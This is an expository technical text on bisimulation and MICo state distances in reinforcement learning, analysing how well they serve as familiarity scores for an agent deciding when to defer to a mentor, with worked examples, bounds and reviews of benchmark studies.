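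One remedy they propose is to reward the agent for entering states where it predicts the next state poorly. States then differ in reward even when the task itself gives none, so the distances no longer vanish. But this extra reward fades as the predictions improve, and the distance still covers only the actions that π takes. The paper also cautions that discarding details that look irrelevant to the task could lead to "unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios".

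*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* proposes another remedy, which is to replace the actual reward with a random draw from a learned distribution whose spread is always above zero. Two independent draws almost always differ, so the distance stays positive even where all rewards are 0.

This does very little for deference. Suppose the predictions for every state have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Two independent draws then differ by about 0.113 on average, and with γ = 0.9 this adds up to a distance of 1.13 between every pair of states, including between a state and itself. An agent would therefore always defer if its threshold were below 1.13 and never defer if it were higher. The method was designed to keep a neural network learning when rewards are absent, and a uniform positive distance may be enough for that. The method gives better distances once rewards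 arrive, because the predictions cover several steps ahead and begin to differ between states.

### The 2025 counterexample

All the failures so far involve actions that π does not take. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object to d^π on different grounds: they argue that it can overlook differences between actions that π does take. Their example has three states, and π chooses between the listed actions with equal probability:

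| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | a₀ | 0 | s₁ |
| s₁ | a₁ | 1 | s₃ |
| s₂ | a₀ | 0 | s₂ |
| s₂ | a₂ | 1 | s₃ |
| s₃ | a₀ | 0.5 | s₃ |

The expected reward is 0.5 in every state, so Δ is 0 and all distances are 0. Zhang and colleagues find this unacceptable because π uses different actions in s₁ and s₂, a₁ in one and a₂ in the other. An agent that merged the two states would have to act the same way in both.

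They trace the problem to the order of two operations. The definition of d^π averages the rewards over actions and then takes the difference. Their repair takes the difference for each pair of actions and then averages. It uses one distance between state-action pairs, which we can call g, and one between states, u:

g((x, a), (y, b)) = |R(x, a) − R(y, b)| + γ · E[u(x′, y′)]

u(x, y) = the average of g((x, a), (y, b)) when π chooses a in x and, independently, b in y

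The value bound still holds because an average of absolute differences is never smaller than the absolute difference of the averages. In the example, the repaired distance between s₁ and s₂ is 4 / ((2 − γ)(4 − γ)), or about 1.17 for γ = 0.9. The paper gives half this value because its calculation uses a reward of 0.5 for a₁ and a₂ instead of the 1 specified in the example.

However, the distance from s₁ to itself is also 1.17. Two independent runs from s₁ receive the same rewards with the same probabilities as one run from s₁ and another from s₂, so the equations for the two distances are identical. The distance between s₁ and s₂ is positive because π is random, not because the states differ. Subtracting half of each self-distance, as in the reduced MICo distance, gives 0 again, so the repair fails to separate the pair of states it was designed for.

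It does separate s₁ from s₃. One offers a gamble between 0 and 1 and the other a certain 0.5, and their distance after the same subtraction is about 0.32. This is an improvement for an agent whose objective includes risk as well as averages.

Zhang and colleagues tested the repair by adding it to MICo and one other method on nine simulated control tasks. In their original form, both methods did worse than the plain learning algorithm on seven of the nine tasks. With the changes, MICo beat the plain algorithm on eight tasks and the other method beat it on all nine. These results are averages over only three training runs per task. The new versions also learned how much weight to give rewards relative to next states, and tests on three of the tasks suggest that this contributed to the gains. Better task scores do not show that a distance is a better guide to when an agent should ask for help.

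For that purpose, the main limitation is that u still weights every action by its probability under π. Under always wait, the only pair of actions with nonzero weight for s and t is waiting in both, so the repaired distance between them is 0, as before. The distance g is more promising because it is defined for every action. If the agent knows where pressing leads, comparing pressing in s with pressing in t gives 0.9 × 10 = 9.

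### The case for a narrow distance

In these examples, d^π and U^π are still correct for predicting how π will perform. A distance of 0 between s and t is right under always wait, and so is the collapse of all distances when π earns nothing anywhere. Liao and colleagues call these distances "good enough" when the policy is fixed. The examples show only that we can't use the distances to draw conclusions about a different policy.

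The distance d~ cannot replace policy-dependent distances, because its guarantee covers only optimal values. In the counterexample by Castro and colleagues, the difference in value under π is k times as large as d~, where k is a reward in the problem. Predicting whether an agent's current policy will work as well in a new state therefore requires a distance for that policy.

Considering only one policy also lets the agent generalise. Luo and colleagues observe that a maximum over all actions becomes intractable when actions are continuous. Using that maximum can also require the agent to ask the mentor a huge number of questions. Suppose each state has ten buttons instead of one. Waiting or pressing any button gives a reward of 0.5, and each button leads to G or H depending on the state. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of state. Under d~ any two kinds are 9 apart, so with a threshold below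 9 the agent has to become familiar with every kind separately. Under the always-wait policy, all 1,024 kinds are at distance 0, so a single known state is enough if the agent will only ever wait.

Now suppose the agent is about to start pressing the third button. All that matters about a new state is where that button leads. The distance under always wait leaves this fact out, while d~ includes it along with nine others that make no difference. The distance for the candidate policy divides the states into two kinds, 9 apart, so two known states would be enough. But the agent can't tell which kind a new state belongs to without knowing where the third button leads from there, and it doesn't know this if it has never pressed that button in that state.

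## How much the distance changes when the policy changes

An agent that can't compute the distance for a candidate policy still has the distance for its evaluated policy, which may be roughly right if the two policies differ only a little. Kemertas and Jepson proved a bound that shows how small the difference must be for this approximation to work.

### The bound and its proof

We first need a measure of how much two policies differ. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Equivalently, it is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If the probability of pressing in some state rises from 0 to 0.1, the total variation distance there is 0.1. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between π and π′ in any state. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every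 pair of states

|d^π(x, y) − d^π′(x, y)| ≤ 2δ / (1 − γ)²

We can prove this by tracing the change through the definition of d^π, which adds the reward gap to the discounted Wasserstein distance between next-state distributions.

The expected reward in a state changes by at most δ, because a share δ of the probability moves between actions whose rewards differ by at most 1. The reward gap between x and y depends on two expected rewards, so it changes by at most 2δ.

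The distribution over next states changes too. A given action leads to the same distribution under both policies, so at most δ of the probability moves to different states. Distances are at most 1/(1 − γ) because rewards differ by at most 1 at every step. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new next-state distributions of x is therefore at most δ/(1 − γ), and likewise for y. By the triangle inequality, the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions of x and y changes by at most 2δ/(1 − γ).

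That calculation holds the distance between next states fixed, but this distance is d^π itself, which also changes. Let m be the largest change for any pair of states. As in the proof that d^π is unique, this adds at most m to the change in the Wasserstein distance. Altogether,

m ≤ 2δ + γ · (2δ / (1 − γ) + m) = 2δ / (1 − γ) + γm

and solving for m gives the bound. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) is there because a single different action can change all later rewards, and the other because the policies can differ at every step.

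The proof makes no assumption about where the actions lead, so the bound also covers actions the agent has never tried. The bound also applies to the familiarity score, because the smallest of several distances can't change by more than the largest change among them. If the agent has always waited and now considers pressing with a small probability, it can calculate a bound on the change in its score without knowing what pressing does.

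### When the bound is informative

With γ = 0.9, the bound is 200δ. Distances lie between 0 and 10, so none can change by more than 10, and the bound adds information only if δ is below 0.05. In general, δ must be below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

These are very small changes. To guarantee that its familiarity score rises by no more than 1 when γ = 0.9, an agent may change its action probabilities by at most 0.005. An agent that always waited could then press once in 200 steps on average. If a deterministic policy switches to another action in even one state, as happens in ordinary policy iteration, δ is 1 and the bound is 200, twenty times the largest possible distance.

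### The exact change for s and t

In the four-state problem, we can compare the bound with the true change. Suppose the evaluated policy always waits and the candidate policy presses with probability ε in s and t, so δ = ε. The distance between s and t is 0 under the evaluated policy, so the change equals their distance under the candidate policy.

At every step, a run from s receives at least as much reward as a run from t. The reward gaps therefore never change sign, and their expected discounted total, U^π(s, t), is just the difference in value. Since d^π always lies between the difference in value and U^π, all three are equal:

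d^π(s, t) = U^π(s, t) = V^π(s) − V^π(t) = 10γε / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

The 10 is the distance between G and H.

| Probability of pressing, ε | Exact distance | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 3.10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 20 |
| 1 | 9 | 200 |

For very small ε, the exact distance grows by 90 per unit of ε, while the bound grows by 200. So for small changes, any bound that depends only on δ and γ can be at most about 2.2 times tighter than this one. When ε is large, the bound is much too large because it allows for a new difference at every step, whereas pressing once takes the agent to G or H permanently.

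The sensitivity increases with γ. With γ = 0.99, the distance between G and H is 100, and pressing one time in a hundred already puts s and t about 50 apart. With γ = 0.999, the same policy puts them at 91% of the largest possible distance. Without discounting, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can make the distance jump. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) shows this for chains whose states have labels instead of rewards, where the distance between two states is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that their runs ever reach states with different labels. For example, if G and H have different labels and all other states share a third, the distance between s and t is 0 when the agent never presses, because the labels of the two runs never differ. With any positive probability of pressing, the runs are certain to end up in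 G and H, so the distance is 1.

### Comparing one state under two policies

We can get a somewhat better bound by comparing a state with itself under the old and new policies. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, define a distance between states in different decision processes. Their main definition doesn't help here because it compares the available actions regardless of the policy, so the distance from t to itself within one process is always 0. They also define a version for a fixed policy, but it uses the same policy in both processes.

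That restriction is not essential, because their proofs use only the rewards and transitions that result from following the policy. Each policy turns the original problem into a process with a single action, "follow the policy", and their results hold for any two such processes. We can therefore define c(x) as the distance between x under π and x under π′. It limits how much the value of x can change:

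|V^π(x) − V^π′(x)| ≤ c(x)

If the agent switches from always waiting to always pressing, c(t) is 4.5, which is exactly the fall in the value of t from 5 to 0.5. Likewise, c(s) is 4.5, which is exactly the rise in the value of s from 5 to 9.5. By the triangle inequality that Tao and colleagues prove for states of different processes,

|d^π(x, y) − d^π′(x, y)| ≤ c(x) + c(y)

For s and t this gives 9, which is again exact.

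The quantity c(t) would be useful for deciding whether to defer, because it measures how much the policy change matters in t without reference to any familiar state. But computing it also requires knowing where pressing leads from t.

Without that knowledge, the agent can only use an upper limit on c. The general limit in the paper works out at δ/(1 − γ)² for each state, and adding two of these gives the same bound as before. A step in its proof allows a better one, though. Both policies send at least a share 1 − δ of the probability to the same next states, and a coupling can pair this share with itself. If we keep track of it, we get

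c(x) ≤ δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ)))

With γ = 0.9, the limit on the change in distance is then 20δ / (0.1 + 0.9δ). This gives 1.83 for δ = 0.01, 10.5 for δ = 0.1 and 20 for δ = 1. For s and t, the limit is 2.2 times the exact distance at every ε, so it no longer gets looser as the change grows. It is informative for δ up to about 0.09 instead of 0.05, but still not for a deterministic switch.

### A similar bound for MICo

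Kemertas and Jepson proved their bound only for distances based on the Wasserstein distance. Their argument fails for MICo because a state's MICo distance to itself can be nonzero, so the term that compares the state's old and new next-state distributions doesn't vanish even when the two policies are identical.

We can derive a bound for MICo in another way, using the fact from Castro and colleagues that U^π is an ordinary value function for pairs of states. Let δ(x) be the total variation distance between the two policies in state x. When the policy changes, the reward for a pair (x, y) changes by at most δ(x) + δ(y). The total variation distance between the old and new distributions over next pairs is also at most δ(x) + δ(y), and no pair has a value above 1/(1 − γ). Using the new policy for one step from (x, y), and the old one afterwards, therefore changes the value by at most

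(δ(x) + δ(y)) · (1 + γ / (1 − γ)) = (δ(x) + δ(y)) / (1 − γ)

Replacing the old policy one step at a time and adding up the discounted changes gives

|U^π(x, y) − U^π′(x, y)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_n γ^n · E[δ(x_n) + δ(y_n)]

where x_n and y_n are the states that runs of the new policy from x and y have reached after n steps. Exchanging the two policies in the argument shows that runs of the old policy work as well. If we replace every δ(x_n) and δ(y_n) by the largest value δ, we get 2δ/(1 − γ)², the same bound as for d^π.

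The version with the sum can be much tighter, because it weights each state by how often the runs visit it. Suppose the agent switches to a different action in only one state, and runs from x and y each make an expected 0.01 discounted visits to that state. With γ = 0.9, the distance between x and y can change by at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, while the bound based on the largest δ is still 200. The same weighting works for d^π, because we can bound c(x) in the same way.

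Weighting doesn't help in the state where the agent makes the switch. A run from that state visits it at step 0, and this visit alone contributes 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible distance. The agent can conclude that its old distances are still accurate for states from which it rarely reaches the change, but it can't tell whether they are accurate for the state where it is about to do something new and has to decide whether to defer.

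### Policy iteration with small steps

An agent can also keep δ small on purpose. Kakade and Langford proposed this in 2002 under the name conservative policy iteration. Instead of switching to the greedy policy, the agent mixes a little of it into its current one:

new policy = (1 − α) · current policy + α · greedy policy

The mixing rate α lies between 0 and 1, and δ is then at most α. Kemertas and Jepson compare this with ordinary switching in an algorithm that uses d^π to simplify the problem. Each round of the ordinary version has four steps:

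1. Start with all distances at zero and apply the operator for d^π n times.
2. Group the states so that each lies within a distance ρ of the centre of its group.
3. Compute the values of the current policy, treating each group as one state.
4. Switch to a policy that is greedy for these values, up to a lookahead error of η.

In the long run, the value of the resulting policies falls short of the optimal value by at most

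η / (1 − γ)² + 2γ(2ρ + c_n) / (1 − γ)³

where c_n = γ^n / (1 − γ) limits the error from stopping after n applications.

The conservative version doesn't reset the distances to zero. It starts each round with the distances from the previous one, which are already nearly right because the policy has barely changed. In the bound, a smaller term then replaces c_n, provided that

α < (1 − γ)/2 · (1 − (1 + γ) · c_n)

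With γ = 0.9, this limit approaches 0.05 as n grows, the same figure as before. But for n = 28, the number of applications in most of their experiments, it is only about 0.0003.

Small steps also need more rounds. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) gives a formula in which the number of rounds such a method needs is proportional to 1/α. With γ = 0.9, values of at most 10 and a target accuracy of 0.1, the formula gives 47 rounds for α = 1 and 922 for α = 0.05.

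Kakade and Langford's original method also weighted states by how often the current policy visits them, with later visits discounted. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) describes how the method used this weighting both to find the greedy policy and to decide when to stop. In Scherrer's analysis, errors in the greedy step can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³ with this weighting, compared with 1/(1 − γ)² without it, because a starting state may keep as little as 1 − γ of its original weight, so larger errors there can go unnoticed.

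Small steps are attractive mainly because of their effect on values. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) extends the approach to approximate value functions and derives bounds on the change in performance that are quadratic in α. In such bounds, the expected gain is proportional to α and the possible harm from the policy's side effects is proportional to α². The gain therefore outweighs the harm when α is small enough, provided the agent is right that the greedy action is better.

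### The experiments

Kemertas and Jepson also varied the mixing rate in their problems with 200 states in 20 classes, with γ = 0.9 and ten random seeds. In one problem, the first action moves the agent to the next class and the second returns it to the beginning. The only reward is 1 for taking the first action in the last class. In another problem, the second action leaves the agent where it is, and the agent receives rewards along the way.

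Agents with lower mixing rates improved more slowly, but their performance fluctuated less, and their distances matched the differences in value more closely. The algorithm found the 20 classes at every mixing rate below 1, but at a rate of 1 it failed to find them and its grouping kept changing from round to round. If an agent used such a grouping to judge familiarity, it could defer in a state in one round and act there in the next, without any new experience.

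When n was small, the version that kept its previous distances succeeded, while the version that restarted from zero failed. This makes sense in the problem with a single reward, because after one application from zero, the distance is only the difference in immediate reward, so the 19 classes without a reward are all at distance zero from each other. A mixing rate that started at 1 and gradually fell to 1/64 gave the best compromise between speed and stability.

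These results are better evidence for small steps than the theorem is. A mixing rate of 1/64 is far above the 0.0003 at which the theorem guarantees an improvement for n = 28. The theorem also assumes the Wasserstein distance, while most of the experiments used a Sinkhorn distance. The lookahead error in the experiments was as high as 0.1, which alone adds 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 to the bound on the loss, as large as any value in the problem. Kemertas and Jepson acknowledge that such long-run bounds can be very loose. They also tested only small, finite problems, partly because mixing two neural-network policies is much harder.

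### The lookahead assumption

For an agent deciding whether to defer, the most important quantity in the bound is η, the largest error the agent makes in any real state when it looks one step ahead and picks the action that seems best. A small η means that the agent already knows, in almost every state, what each action would lead to.

In the four-state problem, an agent that groups s with t under the always-wait policy still computes the correct values for that policy. But if it has pressed only in s, in the next step it may use the 9.5 from s as its estimate for pressing in t, and so choose an action worth 0.5 over one worth 5. The lookahead error is 4.5, so the bound on the loss is at least 4.5 / 0.01 = 450, even though no value in the problem exceeds 10.

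The agent can make the same mistake even with correct data for both states. If it treats the group as a single state when planning, its model predicts that pressing leads to G with probability w and to H otherwise, where w is the weight of s in the group. Pressing then seems to be worth 0.5 + 9w, which is more than the 5 from waiting when w > 0.5. An agent that weights states by how often it has visited them will usually give the familiar state more weight, and so will press in both.

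The experiments could not reveal this problem. Kemertas and Jepson produced each greedy policy by adding noise to the true one, and chose the amount of noise to keep η at or below 0.1. The states in each of their 20 classes also behave alike under both actions, so there was no pair like s and t, and an agent that copies what it knows from one member of a class to another makes no mistake.

A small mixing rate slows the damage from a lookahead error but doesn't correct the error. If the agent in t presses with probability 0.01 at each step, the value of t falls only from 5 to 4.59, and the distance between s and t is 0.83. An agent with a threshold of 1 would still regard t as familiar, so it would not ask the mentor. Yet it is more likely than not to press within 69 steps, after which it stays in H permanently.

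## Which policy a learned distance describes

So far, each distance has belonged to a policy we could identify. An agent that plays video games or controls a simulated robot from camera images encounters far too many states to calculate the distances exactly, so it trains a neural network to estimate them while also training its policy. To use such an estimate as a familiarity score, we need to know which policy it describes.

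### The MICo loss

Castro and colleagues built their distance into agents whose network has two parts. An encoder φ turns a state into a vector, called its embedding, and the rest of the network turns the embedding into action values. The MICo loss trains the encoder so that two embeddings determine the distance:

U(x, y) ≈ ½ · (‖φ(x)‖² + ‖φ(y)‖²) + β · θ(φ(x), φ(y))

Here ‖φ(x)‖ is the length of the embedding of x, θ is the angle between the embeddings of x and y, and β is a constant, usually 0.1. When x and y are the same state, the angle is zero, so the self-distance is the squared length of the state's embedding. The angle term corresponds to the reduced MICo distance.

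The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer, which holds the latest one million transitions. At each training step it draws a random batch from the buffer and pairs up the transitions. If one leads from x to x′ with reward r and the other from y to y′ with reward q, the loss penalises the gap between U(x, y) and the target

|r − q| + γ · U_old(x′, y′)

U_old comes from a target network, a copy of the encoder that the agent refreshes only every 8,000 environment steps so that the target doesn't shift with every update. The agent minimises a weighted sum of this loss and its usual loss for action values.

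This is the temporal-difference update for MICo, except that both transitions come from the buffer. The convergence proof requires them to come from π, but the buffer contains transitions from every policy the agent has followed over the last million steps, and the loss treats them all alike.

### A mixture of past policies

Suppose the buffer stopped changing. Because the agent draws transitions at random, the next states it sees for x are distributed as if some policy μ had chosen the actions, where

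μ(a|x) = the share of the buffer's transitions from x in which the agent took action a

The estimates tend towards U^μ, the exact MICo distance for the behaviour policy μ, if rewards depend only on the state and the network can represent U^μ. The policy μ is a mixture that the agent may never have followed at any one time.

The mixture weights each policy by how often it visited a state, so an old policy can dominate it even when much of the buffer is new. Suppose the agent plays episodes of 100 steps, half starting in s and half in t, and switches from always waiting to always pressing. Each waiting episode adds 100 waits to the records for its starting state. A pressing episode adds only one press, because the agent spends the other 99 steps in G or H. When half of the episodes in the buffer come from the new policy, presses make up only 1 in 101 of the records for s and t. The distance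 between s and t is then 0.82 under the mixture but 9 under the current policy. With a threshold of 1, the agent would still treat t as familiar because it knows s, although it has pressed in t about 2,500 times. Even when nine in ten episodes come from the new policy, the distance under the mixture is only 4.3.

The target network adds a second delay. It stays fixed between refreshes, so training can complete at most one application of the MICo operator per refresh. With γ = 0.9, cutting the error a hundredfold can take 44 applications, or 352,000 environment steps. Roh, Bae and Choi (2026), in *PAMD*, test a version of MICo with the same refresh interval and γ = 0.99. There, the same reduction can take 459 applications, or about 3.7 million steps, enough for the agent to replace the whole buffer more than three times.

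The MICo loss does not include an off-policy correction, which would make the estimates reflect the current policy. The correction would multiply each pair of transitions by two weights, one for each action. If presses make up 1% of the records in both states and the current policy always presses, a pair of presses gets a combined weight of 100 × 100 = 10,000 and every other pair gets a weight of 0. Only one pair in 10,000 consists of two presses, so the corrected estimates would be very noisy. The agent would also have to know μ and recompute the weights whenever its policy changed.

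### Deep Bisimulation for Control

An agent with a model of its environment has another option, because it can predict where its current policy would lead from an old state. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced a method with such a model, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). They wanted an encoder that ignores irrelevant details in camera images, such as the clouds above a road. Writing z for the embedding of a state, the loss for two recorded transitions i and j is

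( ‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ · W₂(P̂(·|z_i, a_i), P̂(·|z_j, a_j)) )²

The first term is the distance between the embeddings, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. P̂ is the learned dynamics model, which predicts the next embedding as a Gaussian distribution. W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that uses squared distances. For two Gaussians it has a simple formula:

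W₂² = (squared distance between the means) + (squared difference between the spreads)

The agent therefore doesn't have to search for the best coupling. It trains the policy, the encoder and the dynamics model in turn from the same replay buffer. It trains the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control.

But the loss takes the actions a_i and a_j and the rewards from the buffer instead of using the model to evaluate the current policy. Luo and colleagues point out that all five distance-learning methods they compare, including DBC and MICo, aim to learn a distance for the current policy but sample rewards from older policies.

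When the policy is random, using recorded actions can also give the loss a positive target for the distance between a state and itself, although the distance between an embedding and itself is always zero. For example, if the agent waited in one record of s and pressed in another, the loss compares staying in s with moving to G. The definition of d^π avoids this conflict by combining the actions before it compares the states.

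### The assumption of a continuously improving policy

Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that the distance converges to d^π for the optimal policy π*, provided the policy is "continuously improving". They argue that policy iteration eventually reaches an optimal policy and that the distance has a fixed point for any fixed policy, so the distance can converge once the policy stops changing.

The distance grows steadily over the rounds used to compute d~, but it need not do so throughout training, because a better policy can bring two states closer together. The states u and v from the earlier example are 10 apart when the agent always waits. If the agent improves its policy by pressing in v while still waiting in u, the distance falls to 0.5.

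The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for the distance during training, when an agent most needs to decide whether to ask a mentor. Even the final distance can be the wrong one to use. In the four-state problem, the optimal policy presses in s and waits in t, and the distance between the two states under that policy is 4.5. An agent considering pressing in t, as it does in s, would need the distance under the always-press policy, which is 9.

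Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong argue that the assumption itself may be too strong, because the policy depends on the encoder. In the four-state problem, d^π(s, t) = 0 under always wait, so an encoder that matches the distance exactly maps s and t to the same point. A policy that receives only the embedding must then act the same way in both states, so it can't improve by pressing in s while waiting in t. The encoder would have to separate the states first, but matching the distance won't separate them until the policy changes. In DBC, training the action values also adjusts the encoder, which may separate the states, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

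### Collapsing and exploding embeddings

When the policy receives nearly the same reward in every state, all distances shrink towards zero and the embeddings collapse to a single point. This collapse can sustain itself during training, because a policy that can't distinguish states is less likely to reach the rewards that would separate them.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong also found the opposite failure, in which the embeddings grow without limit. This can happen because the target for each distance includes a prediction from the learned model. If the model overestimates the distance between next embeddings by a factor of k, each round of training multiplies the existing distances by about γk, so they keep growing when γk is above 1. This takes an overestimate of more than 11% with γ = 0.9, but only slightly more than 1% with γ = 0.99.

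Their remedy for explosion is to keep all embeddings and predictions inside a ball of radius

(R_max − R_min) / (2(1 − γ))

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the radius is 5. Two points in the ball are then at most 10 apart, which is also the largest possible value of d^π. The constraint rules out impossible distances, but a distance of 0 between s and t is still allowed.

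To prevent collapse, they combined the extra reward for poorly predicted states with an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action taken between two successive embeddings. The encoder therefore has to keep information about what the agent can control, even if no reward depends on it. But this wouldn't necessarily separate s from t. An encoder could map s and t to one point and G and H to another, and the model could still distinguish waiting from pressing in both starting states. Because the extra reward fades during training, the distance also has to track a changing reward as well as a changing policy.

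In the experiments, the norm constraint stopped the explosion on the pole-balancing task with rare rewards. When Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong added irrelevant noise to the state, plain soft actor-critic also failed, but an agent with the constraint and the extra reward succeeded. They also tested two image-based robot control tasks, with five training runs each. Their full method beat DBC on both, with or without distracting videos in the background. It did about as well as plain soft actor-critic without the videos and learned slightly faster with them.

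### The early benchmark results

Most of the early evidence for these methods came from task scores. Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on nine image-based control tasks. A method that learns by reconstructing the image generally did best on plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than its competitors when natural videos played in the background. In a driving simulator, the DBC agent covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for plain soft actor-critic.

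In 2021, Castro and colleagues added the MICo loss to five agents and trained each on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. The average of the middle half of the scores rose for all five agents. On 12 control tasks without distractions, soft actor-critic with the MICo loss did best. Replacing the DBC loss with the MICo loss in the DBC agent only raised its performance to that of plain soft actor-critic, so the DBC loss had been lowering performance.

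A higher game score does not show that the distance is accurate for a later policy. The score measures how well the policy performs, and the distance affects the policy only through an encoder that other losses also shape. An inaccurate distance can still raise the score by giving the encoder more to learn from. None of these benchmarks tested accuracy directly by saving the learned distance at some point in training, letting the policy change, and comparing the saved distance with the exact one for the new policy.

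### The 2025 study

Luo and colleagues measured something other than reward. They compared five methods that learn a distance with two that don't, on 20 tasks where the agent receives numerical measurements and 14 where it receives images. Varying the kind and amount of irrelevant noise produced 370 task configurations. They trained each agent 12 times per configuration on the numerical tasks and five times per configuration on the image tasks.

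Their measure of quality, the denoising factor, is

(N − P) / (N + P)

P is the average distance between the embeddings of two observations of the same underlying state with different noise. N is the average distance between the embeddings of two observations drawn at random. A perfect encoder gives the same embedding to observations that differ only in noise, so P is 0 and the factor is 1.

This improves on comparing scores, but it tests only one property. An encoder that ignores all noise still gets a factor of 1 if it maps s and t to the same point, as long as it separates some other states. The factor also depends on the agent's policy, which supplies the observations. Luo and colleagues warn that a policy can inflate the factor by often returning to similar states under different noise.

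To compare the losses fairly, they trained a separate encoder on the distance loss alone, while a soft actor-critic agent collected the data. The distance losses removed some noise, but less than self-prediction, which trains the encoder so that the current embedding and action predict the next embedding. Adding a distance loss to self-prediction generally didn't improve the results further. MICo's factor stayed low, as expected, since its distance between a state and itself can be positive.

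The scores, too, depended heavily on design choices other than the distance. Luo and colleagues repeated six of the numerical tasks with layer normalization, a standard technique that rescales each embedding. The table gives the average scores over the six tasks, where the maximum is 1,000:

| Method | Learns a distance | Without layer normalization | With layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | no | 435 | 546 |
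| DeepMDP | no | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with norm constraint | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | 776 | 772 |

DeepMDP predicts rewards and its own next embedding. With normalization, it scored slightly higher than SimSR, the best of the methods that learn a distance. SimSR also uses self-prediction and its own form of normalization, and judging by further tests, much of its success came from these two features. Across the full set of image tasks, RAP usually performed best and DBC was consistently worst. The grey video backgrounds common in earlier work were little harder than plain ones, which weakens the early evidence that these methods work well despite distractions.

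The study also shows that even the exact d^π is guaranteed to ignore noise only if the policy ignores it. Suppose the wall behind the agent in t is either red or blue and never changes colour, and the policy presses if the wall is red and waits if it is blue. The two versions of t are then 4.5 apart, although the colour has no effect on what either action does. Luo and colleagues note that the problem can occur even with an optimal policy, because such a policy can choose between equally good actions based on irrelevant details.

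### PAMD and the shape of the distance

PAMD, short for pairwise adaptive Mahalanobis distance, changes how the agent measures the distance between two embeddings. DBC and MICo use one fixed formula for all pairs. Roh and colleagues train an additional network that assigns each pair a matrix G, and define the distance as

√( (z − z′)ᵀ · G(z, z′) · (z − z′) )

The matrix sets how much a difference in each direction counts, so the same difference can count a lot for one pair of states and very little for another.

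On a simulated running task, PAMD raised the average score over five runs of a version of DBC from 350 to 524. With the independent coupling that MICo and SimSR use, PAMD reached 878 on the same task, compared with 347 for MICo and 778 for SimSR. The comparison covers only a few control tasks but keeps most other parts of each method fixed.

These gains don't make the distance reflect the current policy any better. Roh and colleagues leave the target unchanged, their theoretical guarantees still assume a fixed policy, and the data still come from a buffer of one million transitions. PAMD need not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two states that are both close to a third may be far from each other.

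The PAMD experiment most relevant to deference tests the loss itself. It used a fixed buffer and a frozen encoder, and trained only the part of the network that turns two embeddings into a distance. An unrestricted network quickly brought the loss close to zero, although the embeddings had not changed. PAMD could not reduce the loss nearly as far with the encoder frozen, so it forces the encoder to learn. In a separate test, an agent trained with an unrestricted network scored much worse on a walking task.

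A small loss is therefore weak evidence that the representation is good, and even weaker evidence that the distances describe the current policy, because the loss only measures agreement with the buffer. In the example with 100-step episodes, where half the buffer is old, a network that puts s and t 0.82 apart fits the buffer as well as any network can, but the distance under the current policy is 9.

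## Distances that do not depend on the current policy

A distance defined without reference to the policy stays valid when the policy changes. The bisimulation metric d~ is the oldest example. Under d~, the distance between s and t is 9 whether the agent waits, presses or mixes the two. If the agent can compute d~ and its threshold is below 9, it will defer in t before pressing there for the first time, but it will also defer there when it only intends to wait.

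But a distance that does not depend on the policy can still bound differences in value for only a few policies. The alternatives differ mainly in which policies the bound holds for.

### What d~ covers

The bound on optimal values from the first section has a stronger version for action values. Le Lan and colleagues prove that for every action a,

|Q*(x, a) − Q*(y, a)| ≤ d~(x, y)

where Q*(x, a) is the value of taking a in x and acting optimally afterwards. Pressing is worth 9.5 in s and 0.5 in t, so for this pair the bound is exact.

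This makes d~ well suited to copying actions. Suppose an agent in a new state y copies the best action from a known state x at distance τ. The action's value in y is at least V*(x) − τ, and V*(x) is at least V*(y) − τ, so the agent loses at most 2τ compared with the best action in y. If it copies at every step, its total loss is at most 2τ / (1 − γ), which is 20τ for γ = 0.9. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* proves a related bound for an agent that carries a policy from one decision problem to another. There, the loss is at most a weighted sum of the distance between the problems and the policy's loss in the original problem.

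These guarantees compare the agent with optimal behaviour. They do not bound the difference in value between two states under an arbitrary policy. In the counterexample by Castro and colleagues, d~ between two states is 1 / (1 − γ), but their values under one policy differ by k / (1 − γ). We can get these figures with the following rewards, where k is at least 1 and every action leaves the agent where it is:

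| State | Reward for a | Reward for b |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | k |
| y | 0 | k |

With γ = 0.9, d~(x, y) is 10, because taking a in both states gives rewards that differ by 1 at every step. But a policy that takes b in x and a in y collects k per step in x and nothing in y. For k = 5, the values are 50 and 0. Their difference exceeds d~(x, y) because the metric compares the two states only under the same action.

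This mismatch can't arise if the policy chooses each action a with the same probability π(a) in every state. We can then compute V^π in rounds, as in the earlier proofs. If the bound holds after one round, the gap in value between x and y in the next round is at most

Σ_a π(a) · [ |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ · W(P(·|x, a), P(·|y, a)) ]

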